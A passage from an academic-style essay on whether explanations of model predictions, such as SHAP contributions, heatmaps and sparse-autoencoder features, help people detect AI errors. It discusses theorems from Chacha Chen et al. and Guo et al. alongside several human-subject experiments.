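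The best reply is that the fact concerns inputs, not labels. Theorem 2 would fail if the explanation contained information about who earns what, but a baseline of unlabelled profiles contains none. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the general point, for statistical methods, that collecting more unlabelled cases from a new population gives a more precise picture of those cases but cannot reveal which of the possible labelling rules produced their labels. To learn the rule, a statistician needs either labels or an assumption that links the new population to an old one. Some example-based explanations do display true labels, and Theorem 2 does not apply to them.

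Ye and Durrett (2021) present a more direct challenge in *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, where explanations helped to predict errors. They tested a model that answers questions about a passage, using passages with an extra sentence designed to mislead it. They then trained a second, simpler model to predict whether each answer was right. Its predictions were correct for 63.6% of the answers when it used the first model's probabilities and some general properties of the text, and for 70.3% when LIME's contributions were added. On two other sets of questions, the improvement was about one percentage point.

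The second model, however, had learned from 500 cases marked right or wrong. Ye and Durrett also chose which contributions to add together, partly from their own sense of the task. For instance, they suspected that a model that gives little weight to the proper nouns in a question is more likely to get it wrong. LIME also helped, because the version without it had the same 500 labelled cases and did worse. But the labels established which patterns in the explanations go with errors. Theorem 2 rules out a gain from explanations alone, so it does not conflict with this result.

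### Cases the model has already seen

The theorems also assume that the case X is independent of the training data and of the model. Developers fit g to the training data, so g may contain some information about the correct label of a case in that data. In practice, new cases are often related to training cases. Someone who applied for a loan last year may apply again, and a hospital may run a model on a second scan of a patient whose first scan helped to train it.

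Repeated cases barely weaken the argument. If the model has memorised an applicant's outcome, it will normally predict that outcome, so the explanation again adds nothing to the prediction. A display that matched her to her earlier application and gave its true result would help, but only because it would show a label.

Independence can also fail because people adapt to a model. Applicants who learn that a bank's model favors a certain job title may start to claim it falsely, and the model will then be wrong more often when that title weighs heavily in its decision. An explanation that highlights the title could then warn a loan officer, but only one who knows that applicants exaggerate their titles. A loan officer without this knowledge of the task would see no reason to question the decision.

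### Information that the prediction leaves out

The proof depends much more on the assumption that Ŷ is the best prediction g can give. Chacha Chen et al. explain in a footnote that this excludes a model whose explanation offers information that could directly improve its bad prediction. Without the assumption, counterexamples are easy to construct. For example, a buggy program might display contributions that add up to "high income" next to the label "low income", and even the alien could notice the mismatch.

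Large language models violate the assumption in a subtler way. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who someone is married to, to three open-weight models and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. It compared two ways of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. One used the model's observable probabilities, such as how likely it was to generate the answer. The other used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether an answer is correct.

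The probe ranked answers better for all three models, with an average relative advantage of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe put the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose by a relative 12% over the model's default answer. So these models contained better predictions than the ones they gave.

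But Gekhman and colleagues first had to train the probe to recognize correctness in the activations, using a separate set of about 2,000 questions with known answers. Without those answers, the activations are long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret.

Work on more interpretable internal features also needs answers already marked right or wrong. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The researchers applied this method to two small Gemma models that answered multiple-choice questions from eight datasets. The features predicted which answers were wrong once the researchers had fitted probes to marked answers.

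Many of the features tracked superficial details, such as the wording of the prompt or the letter next to the correct option. The researchers screened these out, then altered some of the remaining features inside the model to see whether its answers would improve. Wrong answers rarely became right, and the direction of the effect often changed when the researchers reworded the prompt or reordered the options. So a feature can be a useful warning sign without showing why the model went wrong. Someone who saw the feature but had no record of the model's past errors wouldn't know it was a warning sign.

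The assumption is therefore often false for real models. A weaker form of Theorem 2 still holds, because a person usually needs labels or knowledge of the task to tell which of the leftover information points towards the truth. The exceptions are cases like the buggy program, where the explanation clearly contradicts the prediction.

### Ranking predictions by risk

A model's confidence is the most familiar example of information that a label alone leaves out. Chacha Chen et al. don't work through a case like this, but a simple one shows how much depends on what counts as understanding an error.

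Suppose a model makes 200 predictions, each a choice between two answers. It is 95% confident in 100 of them and 55% confident in the other 100. It is well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, so 95 of the 100 strong predictions and 55 of the 100 weak ones are correct.

| What the reader does | Strong predictions right | Weak predictions right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
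| Follows every prediction | 95 | 55 | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Reverses the weak ones | 95 | 45 | 140 of 200 (70%) |

The model's answer is the best available one in every case, even when its confidence is low. Someone who has to judge whether each prediction is right or wrong should therefore always say "right". The confidence figures don't change any of her judgments, as Theorem 2 implies.

They are still very useful. Of the 50 errors, 45 are among the weak predictions, so a reviewer with time to check 100 cases would find 45 errors by checking the weak ones, but only about 25 by checking at random. A doctor could order a second test for the weak cases and accept the rest. These readers understand the model's errors better, in the ordinary sense of the word, because they know which predictions are more likely to be wrong, even though they can't say which ones are.

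Theorem 2 is stated in terms of the correlation between Z and Z^H, but its proof shows that no guess is right more often than following the model. A reader who puts the chance of error at 5% for strong predictions and 45% for weak ones has a Z^H that correlates with the real errors at about 0.46. A reader who declares every weak prediction wrong gets the same correlation, although she is right about only 140 of the 200 predictions and would be right about 150 if she never declared an error. The theorem therefore holds for the number of correct yes-or-no guesses, but not for degrees of doubt or for correlation.

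The claim could still hold if calibration counts as knowledge of the task. The model produces the figure "55%", but developers can only learn that such predictions are right 55 times in 100 by checking them against correct answers. Someone who sees 0.55 and 0.95 without knowing this can't tell whether the prediction with the higher number is more likely to be right. Chacha Chen et al. suggest bringing in z by adding the model's error rate on held-out cases to an explanation, and a statement about calibration does the same.

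This defence works, but it broadens the meaning of H. Someone can know that a model is well calibrated without knowing anything about what income depends on. If that knowledge counts as task-specific intuition, then the term covers facts about a model's track record as well as beliefs about the task, and the claim that people need intuition to spot errors is weaker than it sounds.

An experiment on income prediction resembles the numerical example. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to judge from eight attributes, such as age and occupation, whether someone in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. The model was correct on 75% of the cases they saw, and the participants alone were correct on 65%. Some participants also saw the model's well-calibrated confidence, in the form "correct N times out of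 10".

Participants who saw the confidence figures relied on the model more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see them relied on it about equally at every level. However, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly. Zhang and colleagues found that participants were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so knowing how much to doubt a prediction did not help them choose a better answer.

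Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a feature-based explanation could give the same warning indirectly. When a model is unsure, no feature may stand out, so the contributions could look evenly balanced and put people on their guard, even if they don't know what determines income. The researchers showed SHAP-style bars to nine further participants, whose reliance on the model did not follow its confidence and whose accuracy did not improve. With only nine people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. However, the bars could plausibly warn only readers who know that balanced bars go with frequent errors, and that knowledge is itself a form of calibration.

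The difference between ranking errors and judging how likely they are also matters for automated checks. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) describes an attempt to find mistakes made by a program that detects objects in images. Adding the program's internal features to its outputs made it easier to pick out wrong detections in 15 of 16 test conditions. The extra features made the error probabilities more accurate, as measured by the Brier score, in only four conditions.

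### What an accurate model can teach about the task

The d-separation step holds g fixed, as if the person knew the whole model, but she sees only a few predictions and explanations. Developers usually train g on true labels, and the diagram omits this connection. Adding an arrow from f to g creates a path from the explanation through the model and the true rule to the correct label. Only complete knowledge of g would block this path, so an explanation can carry information about the task for someone who knows less.

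The alien could benefit from this. If it knows that the model learned from correctly sorted texts and is usually right, then repeatedly seeing "basketball" highlighted is evidence that texts containing that string tend to be about sports. Chacha Chen et al. write that the alien cannot gain any better understanding of what makes a text belong to the sports category. That claim seems too strong if the alien knows this about the model.

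Suppose someone who has no idea what income depends on learns from explanations that the model predicts income from age. If she trusts the model, she can now label people on her own and get 80 out of 100 right, up from about 50, so her f^H has improved.

However, she has learned only what g contains. When the predictions are on the screen, she could already score 80 by copying them, so the explanations don't raise her score. Her own labels now match the model's in every case, including the 20 it gets wrong, so she can't find its mistakes by comparing the two. If anything, she may feel more certain of the wrong answers, since her own judgement appears to confirm them. Chacha Chen et al. state in their appendix on global understanding that, without assumptions about intuitions, the model limits what people can learn about f and z, however many cases they see.

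With the missing arrow added, d-separation is no longer enough to prove the theorem for a reader who knows only part of the model. The proof that she can't outperform the model then depends on the assumption that the model's predictions already make the best use of whatever it contains. Any weakness in that assumption is therefore a weakness in the whole theorem.

A result about changing populations suggests that even a person who sees the whole model may be unable to find its errors. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) considers someone who has a classifier, labelled cases from the population it was trained on, and unlabelled cases from a new population, and who wants to estimate the classifier's accuracy on the new cases. Without assumptions about how the two populations differ, no estimation method works in every situation.

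For example, the mix of people might have changed while the link between profile and income stayed the same. Or the share of high earners might have changed while their profiles as a group stayed the same. A method that correctly estimates the model's error in one case will get it wrong in the other. The statistician has far more information about the model than any explanation provides, but she still needs to know something about the world to judge where the model fails.

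### Is the result trivial?

According to the theorem, a person without H can't tell right answers from wrong ones. This sounds obvious, since without H she knows nothing about the task.

The counterexamples make the objection more serious. Labelled cases helped Ye and Durrett's second model spot errors, the probes needed known answers, and the reader of the confidence figures had to know that the model was calibrated. One can defend the theorem by counting this extra information as knowledge of the task or of the model's errors. But if every apparent exception can be handled this way, no experiment could refute the theorem, and it can't be used to predict how much explanations will help in a given setting.

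The claim is most defensible as a rule for designing and reporting studies. If explanations improved people's decisions, the participants must have known something that, combined with the explanation, distinguished right predictions from wrong ones, and the researchers should be able to say what it was. Chacha Chen et al. ask researchers to specify the type of task, the kind of understanding they hope to improve and the intuitions people need for the explanation to work, and then to measure or control those intuitions. A hypothesis such as "explanations improve human decisions" leaves all of this out, so a positive result with one group may not carry over to another.

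The result about changing populations has the same form and is useful for the same reason. It shows that anyone who estimates how accurate a classifier will be has to state the assumption behind the estimate, which other people can then check. The result does not itself provide an estimate.

Theorem 2 implies that even an explanation that reflects perfectly how the model works cannot expose a bad prediction by itself, because it describes only g. Researchers have put great effort into making explanations faithful in this sense, and it was reasonable to expect that enough faithfulness would reveal errors. On scans for prostate cancer, for instance, a perfectly faithful heatmap could show a radiologist that the model had based its diagnosis on a dark patch outside the prostate. She would recognise the mistake because she knows where the prostate is. A study that tested the same heatmap on people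 without medical training might find no benefit.

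## What an explanation is worth to an ideal reasoner and to a person

Theorem 2 concerns someone who knows nothing about the task. Guo and colleagues instead start with a reasoner who knows everything about the task except the answer, and use her to work out the most an explanation could help anyone. Their approach comes from statistical decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty.

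### The best score that the information allows

Researchers who use this approach must first define a decision task. The *state* is the unknown fact that matters, and the *actions* are the choices open to the person. A *scoring rule*, u, gives points for each combination of action and state. The *signal* is whatever the person sees before choosing, such as the features X, the prediction Ŷ and perhaps an explanation E. They also need the *joint distribution*, which is how often each signal occurs with each state. In the income example, the state is someone's income, the actions are "high" and "low", a correct answer scores one point, and the table of 100 people gives the joint distribution.

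The ideal reasoner knows all of this. For each signal v, she works out how likely each state s is and picks the action a with the highest expected score. Her average score is the *rational benchmark*:

R(V) = Σ_v P(v) · max_a Σ_s P(s | v) · u(a, s)

Without a signal, she can only give the same answer for everyone, which earns her R(∅). A signal's *value of information* is R(V) − R(∅).

| What the ideal reasoner sees | Best score out of 100 |
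|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 |
| The model's prediction | 80 |
| SHAP contributions, with features treated as independent | 80 |
| SHAP contributions that allow for the overlap between features | 100 |
| Education and age | 100 |
| Education, age, prediction and explanation | 100 |

The ideal reasoner gets the result in the fourth row because she can tell a person's education from the sign of its contribution, and she knows that educated people in this population earn well. With the same numbers, a reader without any knowledge of the task could not find a single error.

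Nobody reasons as well as an ideal reasoner, and the benchmark doesn't require anyone to. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) presents the theory as a basis for comparison with human behaviour, not a description of it.

### Why the ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

Proposition 1 of Guo and colleagues covers explanations that a fixed procedure computes from the features and the prediction. It states that such an explanation is worth nothing to an ideal reasoner who already has both:

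R(X, Ŷ, E) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation can't lower her score, because she can always ignore it. It can't raise her score either, because she knows the procedure and can calculate E herself from X and Ŷ. She can therefore follow any rule for choosing that uses E, even when E is not on the screen. So the two sides are equal.

LIME picks its altered copies of the case at random, so it is not quite a fixed procedure. But its random choices don't depend on the correct answer, so the ideal reasoner could use random numbers of her own and do just as well.

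An explanation of this kind is a *garbling* of the case, meaning that it can be produced from the case without further knowledge of the state. Suppose a clerk copies each person's age from a file onto a slip of paper and leaves out education. An ideal reasoner who sees the file scores 100, but one who sees only the slip scores 80. If the clerk also writes down the wrong age one time in ten, at random, the score from the slip falls to 74. Copying can't add information about income. By Blackwell's theorem, a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision and the scoring rule.

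The model's prediction is also a garbling, because the model computes it from X. Proposition 1 therefore applies to predictions as well as explanations. Predictions are worthless to the ideal reasoner, yet they account for most of the benefit people get from AI help in experiments.

This result implies that the task sets the upper limit on performance, so replacing LIME with SHAP or a newer method doesn't change it. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* calls this consequence counterintuitive. Suppose 95 of 100 applicants repay their loans, and the best possible use of their files would get 96 decisions right. Someone who approves everyone already gets 95 right, so an experiment on that task would find almost no benefit from any explanation, however good.

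The limit holds only if X includes everything the person can see. A doctor may notice that a patient looks unwell, which the model's features don't record. Researchers can check for such private information by giving the ideal reasoner the doctor's decisions along with the model's features. If the ideal reasoner's benchmark goes up, the doctor had information that the features lack.

### Three values of an explanation

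Guo and colleagues define three quantities.

The *theoretic value* is R(X) − R(∅), the most anyone could gain from information about the individual case. In the income example it is 50 points.

The *human-complementary value* is R(X) − R(A^H), where A^H is the set of decisions people make without the explanation. R(A^H) is the score an ideal reasoner would get if she saw only those decisions, and it can be higher than the people's own score. If someone got every case wrong, the ideal reasoner would reverse every answer and score 100. For the colleague who labels people by age, R(A^H) is 80, which leaves 20 points to gain.

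Part of this value may be available from the explanation itself. To measure that part, researchers compare R(A^H) with R(A^H, E), the benchmark when the ideal reasoner also sees the explanation. With the simpler SHAP display, the colleague's 20 points are all out of reach this way, because both the display and his answers depend only on age. He could gain them only if the display made him look again at people's education. In a test with chest X-rays, the images held about 0.12 more value than the human decisions did, but the explanations alone supplied little of it. (Those decisions came from a rule that the researchers applied to radiologists' reports.)

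The *behavioral value* is the average difference in score between people who see the explanation and people who see everything except the explanation. Measuring it requires a randomized experiment. It is negative if the explanation makes people's decisions worse. It can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation score lower than they would by always giving the same answer.

In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends calculating the first two values before recruiting anyone to measure the third. If either is small, a null result is likely and would reveal little about the explanation.

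### People who know something but not everything

Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited reasoner whom an explanation can still help.

A *misinformed* reasoner works from a garbled version of the case. For example, a loan officer might skim a long application and miss the line about education. If the display lists a positive contribution for education, she can recover that fact with less effort than rereading the file would take.

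A *misoptimizing* reasoner has accurate beliefs but doesn't always act on them, perhaps because she is tired or short of time. An explanation can help her judge when the model's prediction is probably right, so she can rely on it in those cases. If she knows that income depends on education and sees that the model used only age, she can accept its prediction when age and education suggest the same income, and think longer when they suggest different ones.

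An *uninformed* reasoner, by contrast, has no idea how the features or the predictions relate to the state. Guo and colleagues conclude that an explanation can help such a person only by giving information about the state directly, for instance the probability that the prediction is correct. This is close to Theorem 2. (Whether an explanation must also let people verify the answer is a separate dispute.)

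In the income example, the two results mean that a person with no knowledge of the task can't expect to beat the model's score of 80, while a person with complete knowledge scores 100 without an explanation. So an explanation can help someone beat the model only if they know something about the task but don't yet make full use of the case in front of them.

A person in between may still not benefit. The colleague who believes that income depends on age sees a display in which age decides everything, which matches his view, so he keeps all 20 of his errors. If he also vaguely suspected that education matters, the same display might lead him to check the mixed profiles.

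The results also rest on different assumptions. Chacha Chen et al. have to assume that Ŷ is the best prediction the model can give, which is often false for language models. Proposition 1 doesn't need this assumption, because an ideal reasoner who knows the model could work out anything its internal activations contain. But it does assume that the reasoner has unlimited computing ability and complete knowledge of the joint distribution, which no doctor or judge has.

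### Fake hotel reviews and random highlights

Guo and colleagues used their framework to re-analyse two well-known experiments. The benchmark is hard to estimate for real text because every review is different, so a reasoner who had memorised the dataset's labels would score 100%. The researchers therefore grouped similar reviews and similar explanations into clusters, and chose numbers of clusters that gave a high score without overfitting. The resulting limits are approximate, and the original participants could in principle have exceeded them because they read whole reviews rather than clusters.

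*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) reports the first experiment, which used the hotel reviews described earlier. A linear classifier classified 87% of the test reviews correctly, while people without help classified 51.1% correctly, about the same as guessing. Each condition had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. One group saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model. Another saw two similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake. A third saw a heatmap that shaded randomly chosen words, which Lai and Tan added to test whether any explanation, even a random one, would influence people.

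Guo and colleagues estimate that the real heatmap raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), the similar reviews by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) and the random heatmap by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). These gains are relative to a group that saw the model's prediction but no explanation or statement of the model's accuracy. Lai and Tan's original figures show how often each group followed the model.

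| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.9% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Random heatmap | 69.3% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Two similar reviews | 69.7% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
| Real heatmap | 72.5% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

The real heatmap made people follow right predictions 14.3 points more often and wrong predictions 14.1 points more often. They trusted the model more but became no better at noticing its errors. Their accuracy rose anyway because the model was right on 87% of the reviews. Someone who always copied it would have scored well above every group in the table.

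This also accounts for most of the effect of the random highlights. They contained no information about how the model reached its prediction, so participants can't have learned from them why it was right or wrong. Perhaps shading some words makes a prediction look better supported. The highlights are less likely to have worked by making people read more closely, since people who read the reviews without any help were right only about half the time.

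Another part of the experiment supports this interpretation. Lai and Tan told some participants, falsely, that the model was only 50% accurate, which is no better than chance when there are two labels. These participants scored 70.1%, compared with 61.9% for those who were told nothing about its accuracy. When the message added that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times, the score dropped to 65.1%. Almost any extra detail next to the prediction seems to have made people more willing to accept it, unless the detail was clear enough for them to recognize as a warning.

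People followed the model significantly more with the real heatmap than with the random one (78.7% against 73.4%). Lai and Tan take this as a sign that people can get valuable information from the weights, beyond a "placebo effect". But the extra agreement was no more common when the model was right than when it was wrong, which gives their interpretation little support. The figures for wrong predictions are rough, because each group made only about 200 judgments on reviews that the model had misclassified.

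Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to the room people had to improve. Participants' unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the theoretic value, and an ideal reasoner could have got 40 to 50% of that value from the real heatmap or the similar reviews alone. The calculation shows that people needed help with the task, but not that they used the information in the explanations. Random highlights produced a gain of 0.07, so a positive behavioral value can come from a change in trust alone.

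The choice of baseline matters too. The group that was told the model's true accuracy did better than any group that was given an explanation. Adding a heatmap might make little difference to people who already know the accuracy, but Lai and Tan didn't test this.

In other conditions, participants didn't see the model's prediction. With only a heatmap, which didn't show whether a word pointed towards "genuine" or "fake", they scored 57.6%, a modest gain over 51.1%. Lai and Tan suspect that the gain came from the three practice reviews, for which participants had learned the correct answers. One participant had noticed that the practice review with the most highlighted "My's" and "I's" was fake, and looked for the same pattern afterwards. If Lai and Tan are right, the highlights helped because people had learned something about the task from a labelled example.

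### Beer and book reviews

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) designed the second experiment, reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, to make complementary performance possible. They noted that the AI in earlier studies had usually been much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would raise the score. They therefore chose tasks on which the two were about equally accurate. In the part that Guo and colleagues re-analysed, participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of them, and in pilot tests people alone were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews.

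The baseline was also stronger than Lai and Tan's. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its prediction and its confidence, which the researchers had calibrated. Participants also learned the correct answer after every review, so they could find out how reliable the AI was. About 100 people took part in each condition.

Some explanations highlighted the words that supported the predicted label, and others highlighted words for both labels. An adaptive version added words for the other label only when the AI was unsure. In another condition, one of the researchers picked the most convincing phrases by hand.

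With only the AI's prediction and confidence, people labelled 89% of the beer reviews correctly. This was better than the AI alone and better than unaided participants in the main experiment, who scored 82%. With highlights for the predicted label, people scored 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved on the baseline for either kind of review. In the re-analysis by Guo and colleagues, all eight behavioral values lie between −0.02 and +0.01. The only clear effect is a small harm from showing highlights for both labels on beer reviews (interval −0.03 to −0.01).

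On beer reviews, highlights for the predicted label made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same happened on a third task, law-school admission questions with explanations written by experts. The gains on hotel reviews relied on a model far more accurate than its users. On these tasks, people and the AI were about equally accurate, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

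Book reviews were an exception: when the AI got one wrong, people who saw highlights for the predicted label did about 5% better than people who saw only the AI's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot these errors and relied on the AI less after seeing a few clear ones. This is a guess made after the fact, but it fits the idea that people need knowledge of their own to benefit from an explanation.

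Guo and colleagues estimate that, for these tasks, nearly all the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's own decisions already contained. They write that their framework would have predicted the disappointing result if applied beforehand. That is plausible for this experiment, although they made the calculation after the outcome was known. The hotel reviews show why such a forecast can fail. People can't learn anything useful from an explanation with no complementary information, but it may still change their scores by changing how often they follow the model.

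Hullman also warns that a study is hard to interpret if participants are paid under one scoring rule and researchers evaluate them with another. Bansal and colleagues paid participants 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Always copying the AI would have given them 84% accuracy and no bonus, so they had a reason to gamble on overruling it. Guo and colleagues scored the same participants on accuracy alone.

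### An audit with a language model as the judge

The framework also applies to questions about a model itself. Guo and colleagues trained two small language models, one on toxic online comments and one on harmless comments. An auditor saw a piece of text and one model's continuation of it, and had to decide whether that model had been trained on the toxic comments. The explanations listed one to five of the model's most important sparse-autoencoder features, each with a short plain-English description.

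Guo and colleagues estimate that the first three features contained almost all the information that anyone could use. A fourth and fifth added nothing by this estimate, but the auditor's accuracy still rose slightly with each of these. One or two features made no difference, three raised accuracy by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04 (interval 0.03 to 0.05). Accuracy stayed well below the benchmark, which the researchers take as a sign that the auditor missed much of the available information and might benefit from training.

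The audit differs from the other tasks because the unknown state is a fact about the model. Theorem 1 already allows explanations to help with questions about g, but Proposition 1 may not apply. Its proof requires that the auditor can compute the explanation from what they already see, but features taken from inside the audited model may differ between the two models even when their continuations are identical. In that case, even an ideal auditor could learn something from those features.

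A more basic problem with the 0.04 is that no people took part. The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model that had also written the descriptions of the features. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews how well language models stand in for human participants. In the largest comparison it cites, of 156 experiments, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people, and they tended to exaggerate effect sizes. Hullman and colleagues consider such simulations useful for choosing which experiments to run, but not for confirming a hypothesis about people. The confidence interval around the 0.04 reflects how Qwen's accuracy might vary with different test cases, not how human auditors would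 do with the same features.

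## Intuitions about which features matter and how

People must already know something about the task for an explanation to help them catch a model's errors. Chacha Chen et al. describe two kinds of belief that could supply this knowledge, though either can be wrong. A *relevance intuition* is a belief about which features should matter for the answer, such as that education matters for income and hair colour doesn't. A *mechanism intuition* is a belief about how a feature bears on the answer, such as that more education goes with more income. Someone can have the first without the second, like a patient who is sure that a blood test matters for her diagnosis but doesn't know whether a high result is good.

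Different explanations let a reader use different beliefs about the features. A heatmap that only shades the important words lets her judge relevance. To judge mechanism, she also has to see which way each feature pushed the prediction. The plus and minus signs of SHAP contributions show this, as does a counterfactual such as "had you been older". Showing similar past cases is less direct, but Chacha Chen et al. suggest that it can narrow her attention to the relevant part of the input.

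### From a belief to a doubt

The diagram behind Theorem 2 has no arrow between the explanation, E, and the intuition, H. Chacha Chen et al. now add one from E to H, because an explanation can bring to mind knowledge that a person has but isn't using. A loan officer, for example, has no reason to remind herself that the weekday on which someone applied doesn't help predict whether they will repay. If a display shows that the model relied on the weekday, she remembers this, sees the conflict, and doubts the prediction.

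When there are only two labels and she doubts the model's label strongly enough, she will choose the other one. Her belief about the error (Z^H) then changes before her answer (Y^H) does, as it did for Ana, who overruled the model on young graduates without knowing what they earn. A mechanism intuition can work the same way. In an example from Chacha Chen et al., someone believes that education makes reoffending less likely, sees that a model predicts reoffending because of a defendant's education, and concludes that the model is wrong.

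The doubt is informative only if the intuition behind it is correlated with model error, z. In other words, conflicts have to be more common among wrong predictions than among right ones. Nothing about the explanation guarantees this, so the link between H and z is only a dashed line in the diagram. (In their own experiment, on income profiles, Chacha Chen et al. compare people who can use such beliefs with people who can't.)

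A relevance intuition can single out individual predictions only if the model's reasons vary from case to case. In the original income example, age decided all 100 predictions, so a reader who believes that only education should matter has the same reason to doubt each one and can't tell which 20 are wrong. To find those, she needs the mechanism intuition that educated people earn more.

### What a doubt is worth

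Suppose another model relies mainly on education for 70 people out of 100 and mainly on age for the other 30. It is right about 63 of the 70 (90%) and 18 of the 30 (60%), or 81 in total. A reader who thinks age shouldn't matter will doubt the 30 predictions that rely on it. Her doubts are correlated with the model's errors, since 12 of its 19 mistakes are among those 30.

| What she does with the 30 age cases | Right among the 70 | Right among the 30 | Total |
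|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the predictions | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Reverses them all | 63 | 12 | 75 |
| Judges them herself, with 70% accuracy | 63 | 21 | 84 |

Reversing the predictions costs her six points because most of the ones she doubts are right. If she judges the cases herself, she gains three points, because she is more accurate on them than the model. In general, if she doubts a share q of the predictions, the model's accuracy on them is a and her own is h, her score changes by

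q(h − a).

If she reverses every prediction she doubts, her accuracy on those cases is 1 − a, where a is the model's accuracy on them, so reversing helps only if the model is right less than half the time. Judging those cases herself helps only if her own accuracy, h, is greater than a. If h were 55% on the age cases, she would score 79.5, slightly worse than the model, even though the model is more likely to be wrong on the cases she doubts.

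Now suppose the model is right 81% of the time in both groups. Its overall accuracy is still 81%, but if she judges the age cases herself with 70% accuracy, she scores 77.7%. Her intuition, her skill and the displays are the same as before, but this time her doubts lower her score by 3.3 points. She can't tell from the displays which situation she is in, because they don't show how often the model is right when it relies on age.

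A relevance conflict is therefore a reason to doubt a prediction, but not to reverse it. Even a person who has no better answer can use her doubts, as she could use a model's confidence figures, to choose which cases someone should check more thoroughly.

### Not predictive and not permissible

People who say that a feature should not matter can mean either that it carries no information about the answer or that decision makers have no right to use it even if it does. Chacha Chen et al. give race in predicting reoffending as an example of a relevance intuition, and suggest that a prediction that relies on it may be more likely to be incorrect. But race could be correlated with recorded reoffending, for instance because police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, and it would still be wrong for a judge to use it. Someone who objects because judges have no right to use race has good reason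 to reject the model, but no special reason to think that its prediction about a particular defendant is incorrect.

People's objections to a feature often mix doubts about whether it predicts the outcome with moral concerns about using it. Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, surveyed 576 people about the features used by COMPAS, a commercial tool that some US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime. In a pilot survey, relevance was the most common reason people gave for calling a feature fair or unfair, appearing in 74% of responses. But respondents also cited privacy and whether a person has any choice about the feature. Among the 196 crowdworkers in the main survey, 67% thought it unfair to use the criminal history of a defendant's family and friends. Some of them may have thought that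 nobody should suffer for what their relatives did. Others may have thought that this history predicts nothing, and only that objection gives a reason to expect errors.

The survey also suggests that people's intuitions about mechanism vary more than their intuitions about relevance. Respondents largely agreed on whether some of the ten inputs were relevant, but they did not agree as closely for any input on whether it could cause a defendant to breach bail. It may therefore be riskier for a designer to assume that people share beliefs about mechanism than to assume they share beliefs about relevance.

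*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) reports a 600-person experiment that shows what can happen when people's objections to a feature are unrelated to whether the model is wrong. Participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. They all saw the same AI predictions, eight right and six wrong. One group saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlights on words that predict gender, such as "husband". A third saw no explanations. The highlights came from two real models that used separate vocabularies but agreed on all 14 biographies.

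People who saw the gendered words rated the AI as less fair, at 2.54 on a five-point scale compared with 3.53 for the job-related words. They also overrode it more often, by 4.5 percentage points according to *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's summary of the experiment. But they were no better at telling wrong predictions from right ones. Accuracy was 58.0% with gendered words, 56.9% with job-related words and 59.5% with no explanation, and the differences were not statistically significant.

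The extra overrides did change whom the errors affected. Without explanations, participants mistook professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often when the professors were women than when they were men. When the explanations showed gendered words, this gap fell to 9.7 points. That is a success if the aim is to stop a model from disadvantaging women, but it would not show up in overall accuracy.

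People also do not always disregard a forbidden feature. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes an experiment on loan predictions in which many participants who saw that the model used gender wrote that gender "should not be a deciding factor". Overall, though, the explanations made decisions less equal between men and women. One participant accepted a favourable prediction for a man because, according to the AI, men were more likely to repay. This participant had learned from the display how the model used gender and taken it as a fact about borrowers.

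### Snow, asthma and groundwater

In the best-known successes of relevance and mechanism intuitions, people found a flaw in a whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created such a flaw by training a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

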